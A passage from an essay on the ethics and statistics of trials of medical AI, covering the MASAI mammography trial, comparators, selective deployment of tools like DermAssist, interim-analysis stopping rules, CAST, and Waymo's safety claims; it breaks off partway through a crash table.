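The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit of AI. Random assignment should have put roughly the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the gap of 65. Some of the extra cancers were probably ones that standard reading would have caught at the next screening. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have troubled the woman if nobody had found them. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, which is an extreme assumption, removing them from the AI group would leave 273 of 355 cancers found at screening, or 76.9 per cent, and more than half of the improvement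 would disappear.

Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think the truth is much better than this. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be overdiagnosed. But about half of these were high-grade, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thought this pattern suggested a real benefit. Sánchez (2026) is more cautious in *Augmentation or erosion?*, noting that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because if the AI is mostly finding cancers earlier, the number found in the control group should catch up.

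### What the trial settles

For a programme like Sweden's, MASAI seems to end the disagreement that justified the trial. This very large randomised trial is strong evidence against the view that AI-supported reading misses many more dangerous cancers than double reading, though it hasn't yet shown that AI saves lives. If the AI is about as good and frees up almost half of the reading time, a programme short of radiologists needs a reason not to use it. Cost could be one, since the researchers have not yet reported whether the system is worth its price.

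The result is harder to apply elsewhere because all the reading took place in one unit, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The improvement held across age groups and levels of breast density, but the researchers did not record the women's race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether it held across ethnic groups. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, several Swedish and Danish programmes already use AI while randomised trials continue in Norway, Australia and the UK. The two are consistent if the trials are testing other systems or other ways of using them.

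The AI has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* uses stored mammograms from Norway to compare a version of the kind used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the proportion stayed at about 45 per cent. So the update looks at least as good, and demanding another trial of 100,000 women before anyone installs it would be excessive. The MASAI researchers are keeping their images to rerun through new versions. Rerunning them can show whether the scores change, but not whether radiologists who have used the system for years will start to trust it too much.

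### When four out of five trials succeed

MASAI is one of many trials that favoured AI. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 randomised trials published between 2018 and November 2023. The main result was favourable in 70 of them, or 81 per cent. The count is now three years old, but a newer one would raise the same question about equipoise. If experts are uncertain before each trial, the new option shouldn't win much more than half the time.

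Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues applied this reasoning to drug trials in *The uncertainty principle and industry-sponsored research* (2000), which examined 136 trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The new treatment did better in 47 per cent of trials funded by governments and non-profit organisations, about what one would expect from genuine uncertainty. It did better in 74 per cent of industry-funded trials. The team suspected that companies were running trials they expected to win, and urged them to choose appropriate comparators and report all their results.

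The AI trials did better than either group, and by a stricter standard. Of the 81 trials that set out to show an improvement, 65 (80 per cent) found a statistically significant one. Researchers commonly plan a trial to have an 80 or 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they hope for, if the effect is real. An 80 per cent success rate is therefore roughly what we would see in the remarkable case that nearly every one of these tools worked as well as its developers had hoped.

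One possible explanation is that researchers don't publish their failures, and Han and colleagues think some publication bias is likely. Suppose that only half of all AI trials succeed and that researchers publish every success. The 70 published successes would then imply 70 failures, but only 16 appeared in print. Researchers would have left the other 54 unpublished, more than three for every failure they published. That ratio is possible but high, so publication bias is probably not the whole explanation.

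Easy endpoints might also explain why so many of the trials succeeded. More than half measured how well the AI helped doctors detect or diagnose something, but these trials succeeded slightly less often than the rest (35 of 46, against 35 of 40). Easy endpoints could still be part of the explanation, because many of the other trials also used surrogates, such as the time a patient's blood sugar stayed within a target range.

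The comparators probably matter more. Of the 86 trials, 58 compared clinicians with AI help to clinicians without it. A second check usually finds something extra, so experts may not have been very uncertain about the result. Only eight trials compared an AI system alone with clinicians. Six of those had favourable results, but eight trials are too few to show whether this is a harder test.

A trial can be ethical even when developers are confident of the result, because the wider expert community may still have doubts. But those doubts should shrink as results come in. Han and colleagues counted 37 trials in gastroenterology. Nearly all measured detection or diagnosis, and 29 had favourable results. Four groups ran 24 of the 37. After so many trials, researchers would learn very little from another test of whether AI helps doctors find more polyps. They still don't know whether finding the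 extra polyps prevents cancer, and a trial that followed patients long enough to find out would meet Freedman's second condition much better.

### Better than what?

MASAI's result also depends on its comparator, which was a pair of radiologists. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, according to *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI system used in MASAI. An American hospital that adopted the system would be adding AI to a single reader rather than replacing a second one. It might well find more cancers, but it could not expect the same reduction in workload.

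The comparator is often much weaker than two specialists. Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where many of the clinicians have less training than doctors. It worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that runs in the background during a visit and alerts the clinician to possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of these clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

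This was the right comparison for Penda's patients, though it would be a poor guide for a teaching hospital. The result also rests on a surrogate endpoint, errors that independent doctors judged from written records, so a tool that only prompted clinicians to write fuller notes might have looked better than it was. Patients in the two groups reported similar rates of recovery. Staff at Penda and OpenAI wrote the study, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. I still expect most experts to think the tool is more likely to help than to harm, but they could reasonably disagree, because the reviewers found fewer errors but there was no clear difference in recovery.

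A different comparison can change the verdict on the same system. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92. From these results, a hospital would conclude that giving its doctors access makes no difference, but that the model diagnoses better than they do. It should not decide either question on this evidence alone, because written cases have the same weaknesses as stored images.

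The AI can also change the comparator. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma (a polyp that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of patients before their clinics adopted an AI system, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. But if relying on AI does weaken doctors' skills, a trial that begins after the tool is in wide use will make it look better than it is, because the unaided doctors in the control group will have become worse.

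People who run these trials find the choice difficult. Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 investigators from trials of AI screening for diabetic retinopathy for *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*. One noted that usual care varies enormously between health systems, and some already have an AI tool, so a trial there would compare one AI with another. Another complained that developers train their systems on images from very expensive cameras and end up with "a Cadillac that literally can't be driven on the roads" of poorer countries. This investigator also thought it unethical to assume that a trial must cost $40 million, because poorer countries could then never afford good evidence about their own patients.

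### Releasing a system for some patients first

A system may do better for most patients and worse for a minority. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, describe three ways a developer could respond. Under delayed deployment, nobody gets the system until it works well for every group. Under expedited deployment, everybody gets it as soon as it works well for most people. Under selective deployment, only the groups it works well for get it.

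Their easier example is a tool from the University of Cambridge that predicts how women with breast cancer will respond to different treatments. The researchers built it with data from almost a million women and excluded men. Only about one man gets breast cancer for every hundred women, and the disease differs enough between the sexes that predictions based on women might be wrong for men. Vandersluis and Savulescu think the researchers were right to leave men out. Men are no worse off than before, and withholding the tool from women until it worked for men would have hurt many people without helping anyone.

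Their harder example is DermAssist, a Google app that suggests what a skin problem might be from photographs. In 2020, Google scientists reported that the underlying system was about as accurate as dermatologists and more accurate than GPs or nurses. Google then released the app in Europe for people of all skin tones. But only 46 of the 16,530 training samples came from people with the darkest type of skin. Since the system covered 26 conditions, the training data had no examples of many of them on the darkest skin. Only one of the 4,146 samples used to check the system came from someone with that skin type, so the comparison with dermatologists was almost entirely based on people with lighter skin.

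Google said it had gathered more data before the launch, but it has not published figures on how the app performs in use, and nobody has tested it in a prospective trial. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore ask, hypothetically, what Google should have done if the app helped light-skinned people with melanoma but harmed dark-skinned people by missing theirs. They rule out expedited deployment because it would sacrifice one group's health for another's. Of the two remaining options, they prefer selective deployment, provided the developer is open about it, urgently collects the missing data, and makes it easier for the excluded group to see a dermatologist in the meantime.

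One objection is that dark-skinned patients have already suffered discrimination in medicine, and this plan puts them last again. That discrimination may also be why the data is missing, since patients who have had less access to doctors, or who distrust researchers because of past abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, appear less often in medical datasets. Men with breast cancer have no comparable history, so the right decision for them isn't necessarily right for dark-skinned patients.

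Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that delay would deny light-skinned patients, who get melanoma about 30 times as often as dark-skinned patients, a better diagnosis without giving one to any dark-skinned patient. They draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but that a large enough benefit to others can outweigh them. They would instead give dark-skinned patients priority through better access to specialists and more spending on data.

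This is a good answer to someone who would delay the app indefinitely, but a less convincing defence of a company that could have collected the data and chose not to. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge the difference, noting that the Cambridge researchers had a small budget whereas Google was worth 1.5 trillion dollars. They also admit that selective deployment could encourage companies to build a product for the majority and make vague promises to everyone else. They want regulators to check that there is a scientific reason for the gap and a timetable for closing it. Without an enforceable timetable, I think the objection succeeds, since the exclusion is acceptable mainly because it is temporary.

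Applying the equipoise test to each group separately could improve on plain exclusion. If experts agree that the app is better for light-skinned people than what they would otherwise rely on, the developer can release it to them. Experts may not know enough to agree on whether the app is better or worse for dark-skinned people. In that case, the developer should test it on stored images from dark-skinned patients and, if the results are promising, run a trial in which a dermatologist also examines every participant. Those patients would get expert care at once, and the trial would produce the data that exclusion alone does not.

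Such a trial should compare the app with the care that dark-skinned patients actually receive, rather than with its own accuracy on light skin. Doctors tend to diagnose melanoma later in dark-skinned patients, so an app that is less accurate on dark skin might still improve their care. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that an app that wrongly worries many dark-skinned users could do them more good than harm if it also sends more of those with melanoma to a specialist in time. In that case they would release it to everyone, with honest figures on its accuracy for each group.

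Selective deployment also requires telling the groups apart. This is fairly easy for men and women with breast cancer, but harder for skin tone, which varies continuously. The patients a system serves badly may also not belong to any named group. Developers can add software that detects when an image is unlike the training data, but it is often unreliable. Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delaying deployment where nobody can reliably keep the system from being used on the people it would harm.

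### What investigators should commit to in advance

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it. The investigators Youssef and colleagues interviewed worried about screening more people for diabetic retinopathy where those who tested positive could not get treatment. For *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026), Nichol, Youssef and colleagues put this and other problems to a panel of 14 American experts, including ophthalmologists, bioethicists and patient advocates. The panel considered a trial of an AI system that screens young people with diabetes and gives a result without a specialist.

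Most of the panel thought equipoise was no harder to establish for AI than for other medical interventions. They differed over what the uncertainty should be about. Several said it should concern what happens after screening, such as whether patients go on to get care. Two thought screening alone could be enough, and one warned that the stricter view might become a reason not to screen people without insurance. That warning is fair, because a patient who knows about the disease can at least look for treatment. Poor access to treatment is a reason to measure what happens after screening and try to improve it, not to withhold the test.

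The panel also discussed whether an ophthalmologist was the right comparator. In the first survey, several members wanted to know how the AI compared with an ophthalmologist, while a few thought it could be valuable even if it wasn't as good. Some feared a two-tier system in which the poor got AI while the rich saw specialists. One member pointed out that this system was more accurate than human clinicians when judged against patients' clinical outcomes. In the end, the panel agreed that researchers should explain what they compared the system with and how that relates to the care patients would otherwise get.

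Nichol and colleagues turned the discussion into nine recommendations. Researchers who test an autonomous system should:

- describe the data behind it and how they differ from the trial's patients;
- plan separate analyses for different groups, and state what gap in performance would require changes, monitoring or no release;
- include the kinds of clinic where people will really use it;
- look for inequalities that could affect the results, and plan how to reduce them;
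- record how patients, clinicians and communities influenced the design;
- tell participants what the AI does and whether anyone may reuse their data;
- compare it with current care, using outcomes that matter to patients;
- check whether patients can get the follow-up care it recommends;
- consider whether it will shift costs to patients or poorly funded clinics.

The panel was small and considered a single use of AI, so the list is a starting point. Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, supports the list but thinks that terms such as "bias assessment" leave investigators too much freedom. Sullivan wants them to set the thresholds and the consequences before the trial begins, so that independent reviewers can check whether the system passed. Sullivan also argues that trials should compare two whole pathways of care. An ophthalmologist looking for retinopathy may notice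 a swollen optic nerve, which can be a sign of a serious brain condition, and an AI system built to detect only retinopathy would miss it. But the AI may reach many patients who would never have seen an ophthalmologist.

The set of images used to check DermAssist included only one of the darkest skin type, so nobody could have estimated the system's error rate for that group. If the developers had committed in advance to a minimum accuracy for each skin type, they would have had to collect more images of the darkest skin type or leave that group out of the first release.

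## When do trial rules say to stop early?

Investigators also have to decide in advance when they would stop. They schedule interim analyses, which are looks at the data before the trial is complete, and set a stopping boundary for each one. If they just kept checking and stopped once the results looked good enough, they would often stop because of luck.

### Why looking repeatedly is dangerous

Researchers usually judge whether a difference between two treatments could be due to luck by calculating a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the treatments were equally good. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. So a useless treatment tested once has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to help or harm.

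That chance grows if they test it repeatedly and stop at the first significant result. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023), from a course on clinical trials, puts it at 14.2 per cent for five evenly spaced looks, 19.3 per cent for ten and 24.8 per cent for twenty. With no limit on the number of looks, a significant result is certain to turn up eventually. (Five looks don't give 25 per cent because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones.)

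Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which both treatments worked for 30 per cent of patients. With 142 patients in each group, the difference was not significant. After one more patient was added to each group, there were 45 successes in one and 29 in the other, a significant difference (p = 0.042). Anyone who checked the results then could have stopped the trial and announced that one treatment was better. The trial ended with the same gap of 16 successes, but among many more patients, so the difference was only 4.5 percentage points (p = 0.212).

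Software companies have the same problem when they show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports false-positive rates above 8 per cent when results are checked twice without adjusting for the repeated checks, and above 11 per cent when they are checked four times. An AI developer with a live dashboard can easily check the results hundreds of times.

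### Three boundaries

The remedy is to make each test stricter, so that the chance of a false positive over the whole trial stays at 5 per cent. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson showed doctors how in a two-page note. For a trial whose data are tested ten times, his threshold for each test was p = 0.0107 (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Three boundaries have since become standard, differing mainly in how hard they make it to stop early.

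Stuart Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at every look. For five looks it is about p = 0.016.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's boundary is extremely strict at first and relaxes later. For five looks, the threshold starts at about p = 0.000005 and ends at 0.041. To stop the trial, researchers need about the same lead at every look, measured as how many more patients have recovered on one treatment than on the other. The p-value threshold starts lower because chance is much less likely to produce a lead of that size among 400 patients than among 2,000.

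The Haybittle-Peto boundary is the easiest stopping rule to remember. Researchers stop early only if p is below 0.001, and they use the ordinary threshold of 0.05 for the final test. With four early tests, this could add up to 0.4 percentage points to the false-positive rate, so a stricter version lowers the final threshold to 0.046.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose researchers compare a new treatment with the standard one in 2,000 patients and look at the results five times. The last three columns give the p-value needed to stop, or to declare success at the final look.

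| Patients in each group | Recovered, new | Recovered, standard | p-value | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 128 | 114 | 0.152 | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 400 | 258 | 223 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 600 | 382 | 340 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 800 | 505 | 457 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 625 | 579 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

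Under Pocock's boundary, the researchers stop at the second look, because 0.012 is below 0.016. Under O'Brien and Fleming's, they need a lead of about 45 recoveries. The lead is 35 at the second look and 42 at the third, so they stop at the fourth, when it reaches 48. Under Haybittle-Peto, they never stop early, but the final result counts as a success.

This trial would favour the new treatment under all three boundaries, but doctors would get different estimates of its benefit. Researchers who stopped at the second look would report that it raises the recovery rate by almost 9 percentage points, while those who continued to the end would report 4.6 points.

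The example also shows a weakness in two of the boundaries. Under Haybittle-Peto, the researchers go from unconvinced to convinced between the fourth look and the fifth, even though the lead shrinks from 48 to 46. Under Pocock's boundary, by contrast, a final p-value of 0.036 would have counted as a failure if the researchers had missed the early looks, although it would pass in a trial with no interim analyses. According to the University of Washington course, Pocock himself recommends against using the procedure.

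Pocock's boundary also requires more patients. In one of the course's examples, a trial with no interim analyses needs 165 patients in each group. With four looks, it needs 168 under an O'Brien-Fleming-type rule and 195 under a Pocock-type rule. Gluud and Thorlund say conservative boundaries became generally preferred in the late 1990s or early 2000s, after two decades of argument.

So the claim that a system's record "would have stopped a trial" means little unless it comes with the stopping boundary and the number of times anyone had looked at the data. Some people have made this claim about Waymo's self-driving cars.

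### Spending alpha

The original Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, but committees meet when their members are free. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed dividing the trial's allowed false-positive rate, called alpha, among the looks as they happen. Before the trial, researchers choose a formula for how much alpha they may use by the time any given share of the data is in. At each look, they calculate the threshold from the amount allowed so far minus what earlier looks used.

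In the course's example, researchers plan a trial that will end after 200 deaths and accept a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a benefit. They divide that chance among their looks at the data, using a formula that behaves like O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. At the first look, after 58 deaths (29 per cent of the data), they may use only about 0.003 of the 2.5 percentage points. By 110 deaths they may have used 0.25 points in total, and they keep the rest for the end. They could have taken the first look after 70 deaths instead of 58, as long as the results so far didn't influence the timing.

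### Methods that allow unlimited looks

Alpha spending still needs a planned end. Someone who monitors a released AI system may not have one, and may want to check the results every day for years. Statisticians have developed "always-valid" methods for this, many of which build on a test that Abraham Wald described in 1945.

Suppose the standard treatment cures 60 per cent of patients, and researchers want to know whether a new one cures 70 per cent. They start with a score of 1. Each time the new treatment cures someone, they multiply the score by 70/60, and each time it fails they multiply by 30/40. If the new treatment also cures 60 per cent, the multiplier averages 1, since 0.6 × 70/60 + 0.4 × 30/40 = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 dollars, however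 long the game lasts. So the researchers can check the score after every patient, stop if it reaches 20, and still have no more than a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the new treatment is better.

Factories used Wald's test to check the quality of their output during the Second World War. Medical researchers have seldom used it, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this is because the test may never reach a decision if the true cure rate lies between the two possibilities, for example at 65 per cent.

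Another approach is to spread alpha over an endless series of looks. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) explores doing this with geometric series. In the simplest version, researchers allocate 2.5 per cent to the first look, 1.25 per cent to the second, and half the previous amount to each later look, so the total never exceeds 5 per cent. This is safe but wasteful, because the tenth look requires a p-value below 0.00005.

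Researchers who check the results as often as they like therefore usually need more data to reach the same conclusion. The extra data seems worth collecting for a system that people will go on using anyway. But the guarantee depends on the treatment staying the same. If a developer updates the system every month, the score reflects a mixture of versions, and researchers could miss a bad update for some time because earlier versions did well.

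### Stopping for harm and for futility

Researchers usually set a looser boundary for harm than for benefit, so weaker evidence is enough to stop a trial for harm. The patients joined because the new treatment might be better. Once it is probably worse, they gain nothing from a trial that goes on to prove it beyond doubt, and the standard treatment is still available. Stopping by mistake may mean losing a good treatment, but the participants would be no worse off than if they had never joined.

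This can be consistent with Freedman's test of the open-minded clinician, even though that test is the same for both treatments. A new treatment often has few firm supporters, and it takes less evidence to change their minds than to win over everyone who relies on the standard treatment.

A trial can also stop for futility, when it has little chance of showing a benefit even if completed. Researchers often judge this by conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. Ciolino and colleagues put the usual cut-off at 10 to 20 per cent. Their example is SHINE, a trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke, which stopped after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. By then, 20.5 per cent of patients on intensive control had a good outcome, against 21.6 per cent on standard control, so enrolling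 the rest was very unlikely to show a benefit.

Stopping for futility doesn't produce false positives, but it can make researchers abandon something that works. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* replayed a trial of treatments for multiple myeloma under different rules. Two thirds of the way through, the researchers would have continued under an O'Brien-Fleming rule and stopped under a Pocock rule, although the estimated treatment effects were almost identical (hazard ratios of 0.87 and 0.88, where 1 means no effect).

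### CAST: the treatment everybody believed in

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning against trusting what seems obvious. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those with more of them are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors began prescribing two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the extra beats very effectively. Regulators had approved both for serious arrhythmias, but doctors gave them to many people with few or no symptoms. Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them by April 1989.

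Nobody had shown that the drugs saved lives. CAST began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out, and included a third drug, moricizine. Researchers first gave each patient the drugs to find one that suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Some doctors thought it unethical to withhold a drug that had just suppressed a patient's extra beats, and the trial had trouble recruiting. The investigators were so confident the drugs would help that they proposed to test only for benefit, at a lenient threshold. The data monitoring board asked for a stricter threshold and added an advisory boundary for harm.

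DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that in September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The board had chosen not to know which group was which, and it continued the trial because it decided that 22 deaths were too few to act on. The figures would have crossed the harm boundary. But the clinics had been slow to send in their reports, and the true numbers at that date were 10 and 22, which would not have crossed it. If the board had stopped the trial, the late reports would have weakened its evidence within weeks.

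By April 1989 there was much less room for doubt. *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators' first account of the results, gives the counts for encainide and flecainide:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and cardiac arrests | 33 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 | 22 |

Patients on the drugs were about two and a half times as likely to die. The board recommended ending that part of the trial, although it had seen only about 15 per cent of the deaths it expected.

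Moricizine had looked slightly better than placebo, so the researchers continued with it alone in a second trial, CAST-II. Drawing on the first trial, the board now used a harm boundary twice as lenient as the one for benefit. The researchers also added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment, because the death rate in that period had seemed high. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly in those two weeks on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The board ended the main trial because of these deaths and because the chance that it would still show a benefit had fallen below 10 per cent.

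CAST is a difficult case for measuring equipoise by polling doctors. DeMets and Friedman write that the consensus before the trial was that suppressing the extra heartbeats helped. If an ethics committee had polled cardiologists and applied the 80 to 20 limit from the British survey, it might well have forbidden the trial, and doctors would have kept prescribing the drugs. But the cardiologists had good evidence about the drugs' effect on heartbeats and almost none about their effect on deaths, and as Nix and Weijer argued about COVID-19 treatments, wide use doesn't end equipoise by itself.

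The trial also complicates the usual advice to stop as soon as harm is likely. Researchers can do that with a new drug because hardly anyone is taking it yet. With a drug that 200,000 people already take, the results also have to persuade their doctors, and DeMets and Friedman point out that weak evidence might not have changed what doctors prescribed. The board had to weigh the interests of patients in the trial against those of the far greater number outside it. A board would face the same problem with an AI system that hospitals had adopted before anyone ran a trial.

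Doctors accepted CAST's result and may have applied it too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they went on to avoid flecainide in patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had never studied.

### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

In the made-up trial above, the researchers who stopped first reported almost twice the benefit that the full trial found. Researchers who stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it, because results are more likely to cross a stopping boundary when luck has pushed them up.

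In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 similar trials that had not. They used the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. So if a treatment cut deaths by 20 per cent in the completed trials, it would typically appear to cut them by about 43 per cent in a stopped trial. If it had no effect in the completed trials, it would typically appear to cut deaths by 29 per cent in a stopped one.

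Bassler and colleagues found that, after accounting for trial size, having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to how much a trial exaggerated the treatment's effect. The number of deaths or other outcome events did matter, and the large exaggerations came from trials with fewer than 500 events.

Several statisticians thought the comparison was unfair. In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor called it a logical error, because Bassler and colleagues had in effect sorted the trials by their results. A trial stops early because its results are very good, so the stopped trials are bound to look better than the rest. In a letter published alongside, Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that if researchers average all the trials of a treatment, the lucky and unlucky ones roughly cancel out. Leaving out the stopped trials would make the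 average too pessimistic.

The critics are right that 0.71 overstates the exaggeration. In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori pointed to a second comparison they had made, between the stopped trials and the average of all trials, including the stopped ones. That ratio was 0.85, which still shows some exaggeration. A doctor often has only one trial to go on. If that trial stopped early after 60 deaths, the doctor should expect the real benefit to be smaller than the published one, even if the average over many such trials would be about right.

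Researchers may still have good reason to stop a trial early. The University of Washington course gives the example of a trial that tested whether the drug AZT could stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Researchers planned to include 636 pairs of mothers and babies. After 363 births, 13 babies in the AZT group had HIV, and 40 in the placebo group. If the groups were about equal in size and the pattern had held, finishing the trial would have led to roughly 20 more infected babies than giving everyone AZT. It would also have given a more exact estimate of the benefit, but the benefit was already clear.

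Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming made this point in their letter on the study. They accepted that stopped trials tend to overstate the benefit, but noted that statisticians can correct the estimate. They saw serious ethical concerns in continuing to randomise patients just to measure more precisely how much better a life-saving treatment is. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori answered that researchers rarely make those corrections. They considered early stopping ethically problematic when few outcome events have occurred and an accurate estimate is important, for example because other treatments exist or the new one has serious side effects.

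These positions are closer than they seem. A patient with no alternative only needs to know roughly whether a treatment works, but a patient choosing between two good treatments needs to know how well each one works, and an exaggerated result could lead to the wrong choice. Similarly, a clinic with no radiologist could reasonably accept an early result in favour of an AI system that reads X-rays, while a hospital that would be replacing good radiologists should want the whole trial.

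### Shifting patients towards the better treatment

Researchers who don't want to stop a trial, but are uneasy about giving half their patients the treatment that is behind, can use response-adaptive randomisation. They change the odds of assignment as results come in, so that more patients get whichever treatment is doing better. In the 1930s, before the modern randomised trial, William Thompson proposed assigning each patient according to the current probability that each treatment is the better one. If there is an 80 per cent chance that A is better, the next patient has an 80 per cent chance of getting A.

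*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) collects some of the opinions about this design. One statistician's advice to anyone offered it is "Just Say No". Others have found it better than fixed randomisation on both ethical and statistical grounds.

Much of the hostility to changing the odds of assignment during a trial goes back to a 1980s trial of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, in critically ill newborn babies. After each result, the researchers shifted the odds that the next baby would get ECMO. All eleven babies treated with ECMO survived, and the only baby given the conventional treatment died. This is weaker evidence than it looks. On the simplest calculation, if the treatments were equally good, there was a 1 in 12 chance that the one death would fall on the one baby treated conventionally. Many doctors weren't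 persuaded, and other researchers ran a second trial with fixed odds.

The statistical objection to shifting the odds is that unequal groups make the comparison less precise. A trial that needs 200 patients when it divides them equally needs about 556 to be as precise when it gives 90 per cent of them the treatment that is ahead. Only 56 of those get the treatment that is behind, compared with 100 in the equal trial, so the participants do better as a group. But the trial needs almost three times as many patients to reach an answer, and meanwhile doctors elsewhere go on using the worse treatment. Which design is better for patients overall depends largely on how many people have the illness. For a rare disease, most of the patients may be in the trial, so shifting the odds makes more sense.

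Another problem is that the favoured treatment will look better than it is if patients who join later happen to be healthier and most of them get it. Researchers can adjust for this, but they have to plan for it.

If London's defence of unequal odds is right, it also answers Begg's complaint that shifting them is unethical. The real limit is Freedman's second condition, that a trial must have a reasonable chance of settling the disagreement. The ECMO trial's design may have met his first condition, but with one baby in the comparison group it was unlikely to meet the second.

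Machine learning engineers have had fewer doubts about Thompson's method, and it is now very popular among them. It suits a company choosing between two versions of a chatbot's welcome message, because the company learns within seconds whether each user responds, and a worse message does little harm. It is harder to use for an AI system that reads X-rays, where a missed pneumonia may take days to discover. By then the hospital might have sent hundreds more patients to whichever reader had done better early on by chance.

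## Does the safety record of self-driving cars settle the question?

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In December 2025 the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in the New York Times that its cars had done so much better than human drivers that researchers would have stopped a medical trial with similar results.

The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the central passage from Slotkin in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. Researchers end a study early if a treatment does unexpected harm or works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. "When an intervention works this clearly, you change what you do," Slotkin wrote. Crashes had killed more than 39,000 Americans the year before. They are the second most common cause of death among American children and young adults, and the leading cause of spinal cord injury. In this analogy,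 human driving is the placebo, and everyone who shares a road with human drivers is in the control group.

Slotkin (2026) returned to the subject in July with *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, to explain why a good safety record hadn't won people over. It describes a power cut in San Francisco that left traffic lights dark across a third of the city. Many Waymos stopped and blocked junctions while they waited for remote staff to answer their requests for help. The stalled cars made the local news, although none had crashed and nobody was hurt. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers. Slotkin thinks people compare the machine with the driver they imagine themselves to be, who is better than average.

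Slotkin is chief medical officer for strategy and growth at Geisinger, an American health system. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, also lists Slotkin as a founder of Scrub Capital, which invests in young healthcare companies, and as chief medical officer of Contigo Health, which sells health services to employers. None of these roles gives Slotkin an obvious stake in self-driving cars. Schneier said the article sounded as if Waymo had paid for it, but gave no evidence of this.

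### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo regularly publishes updated crash figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports how many fewer crashes they had than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals below follow from its figures.

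| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
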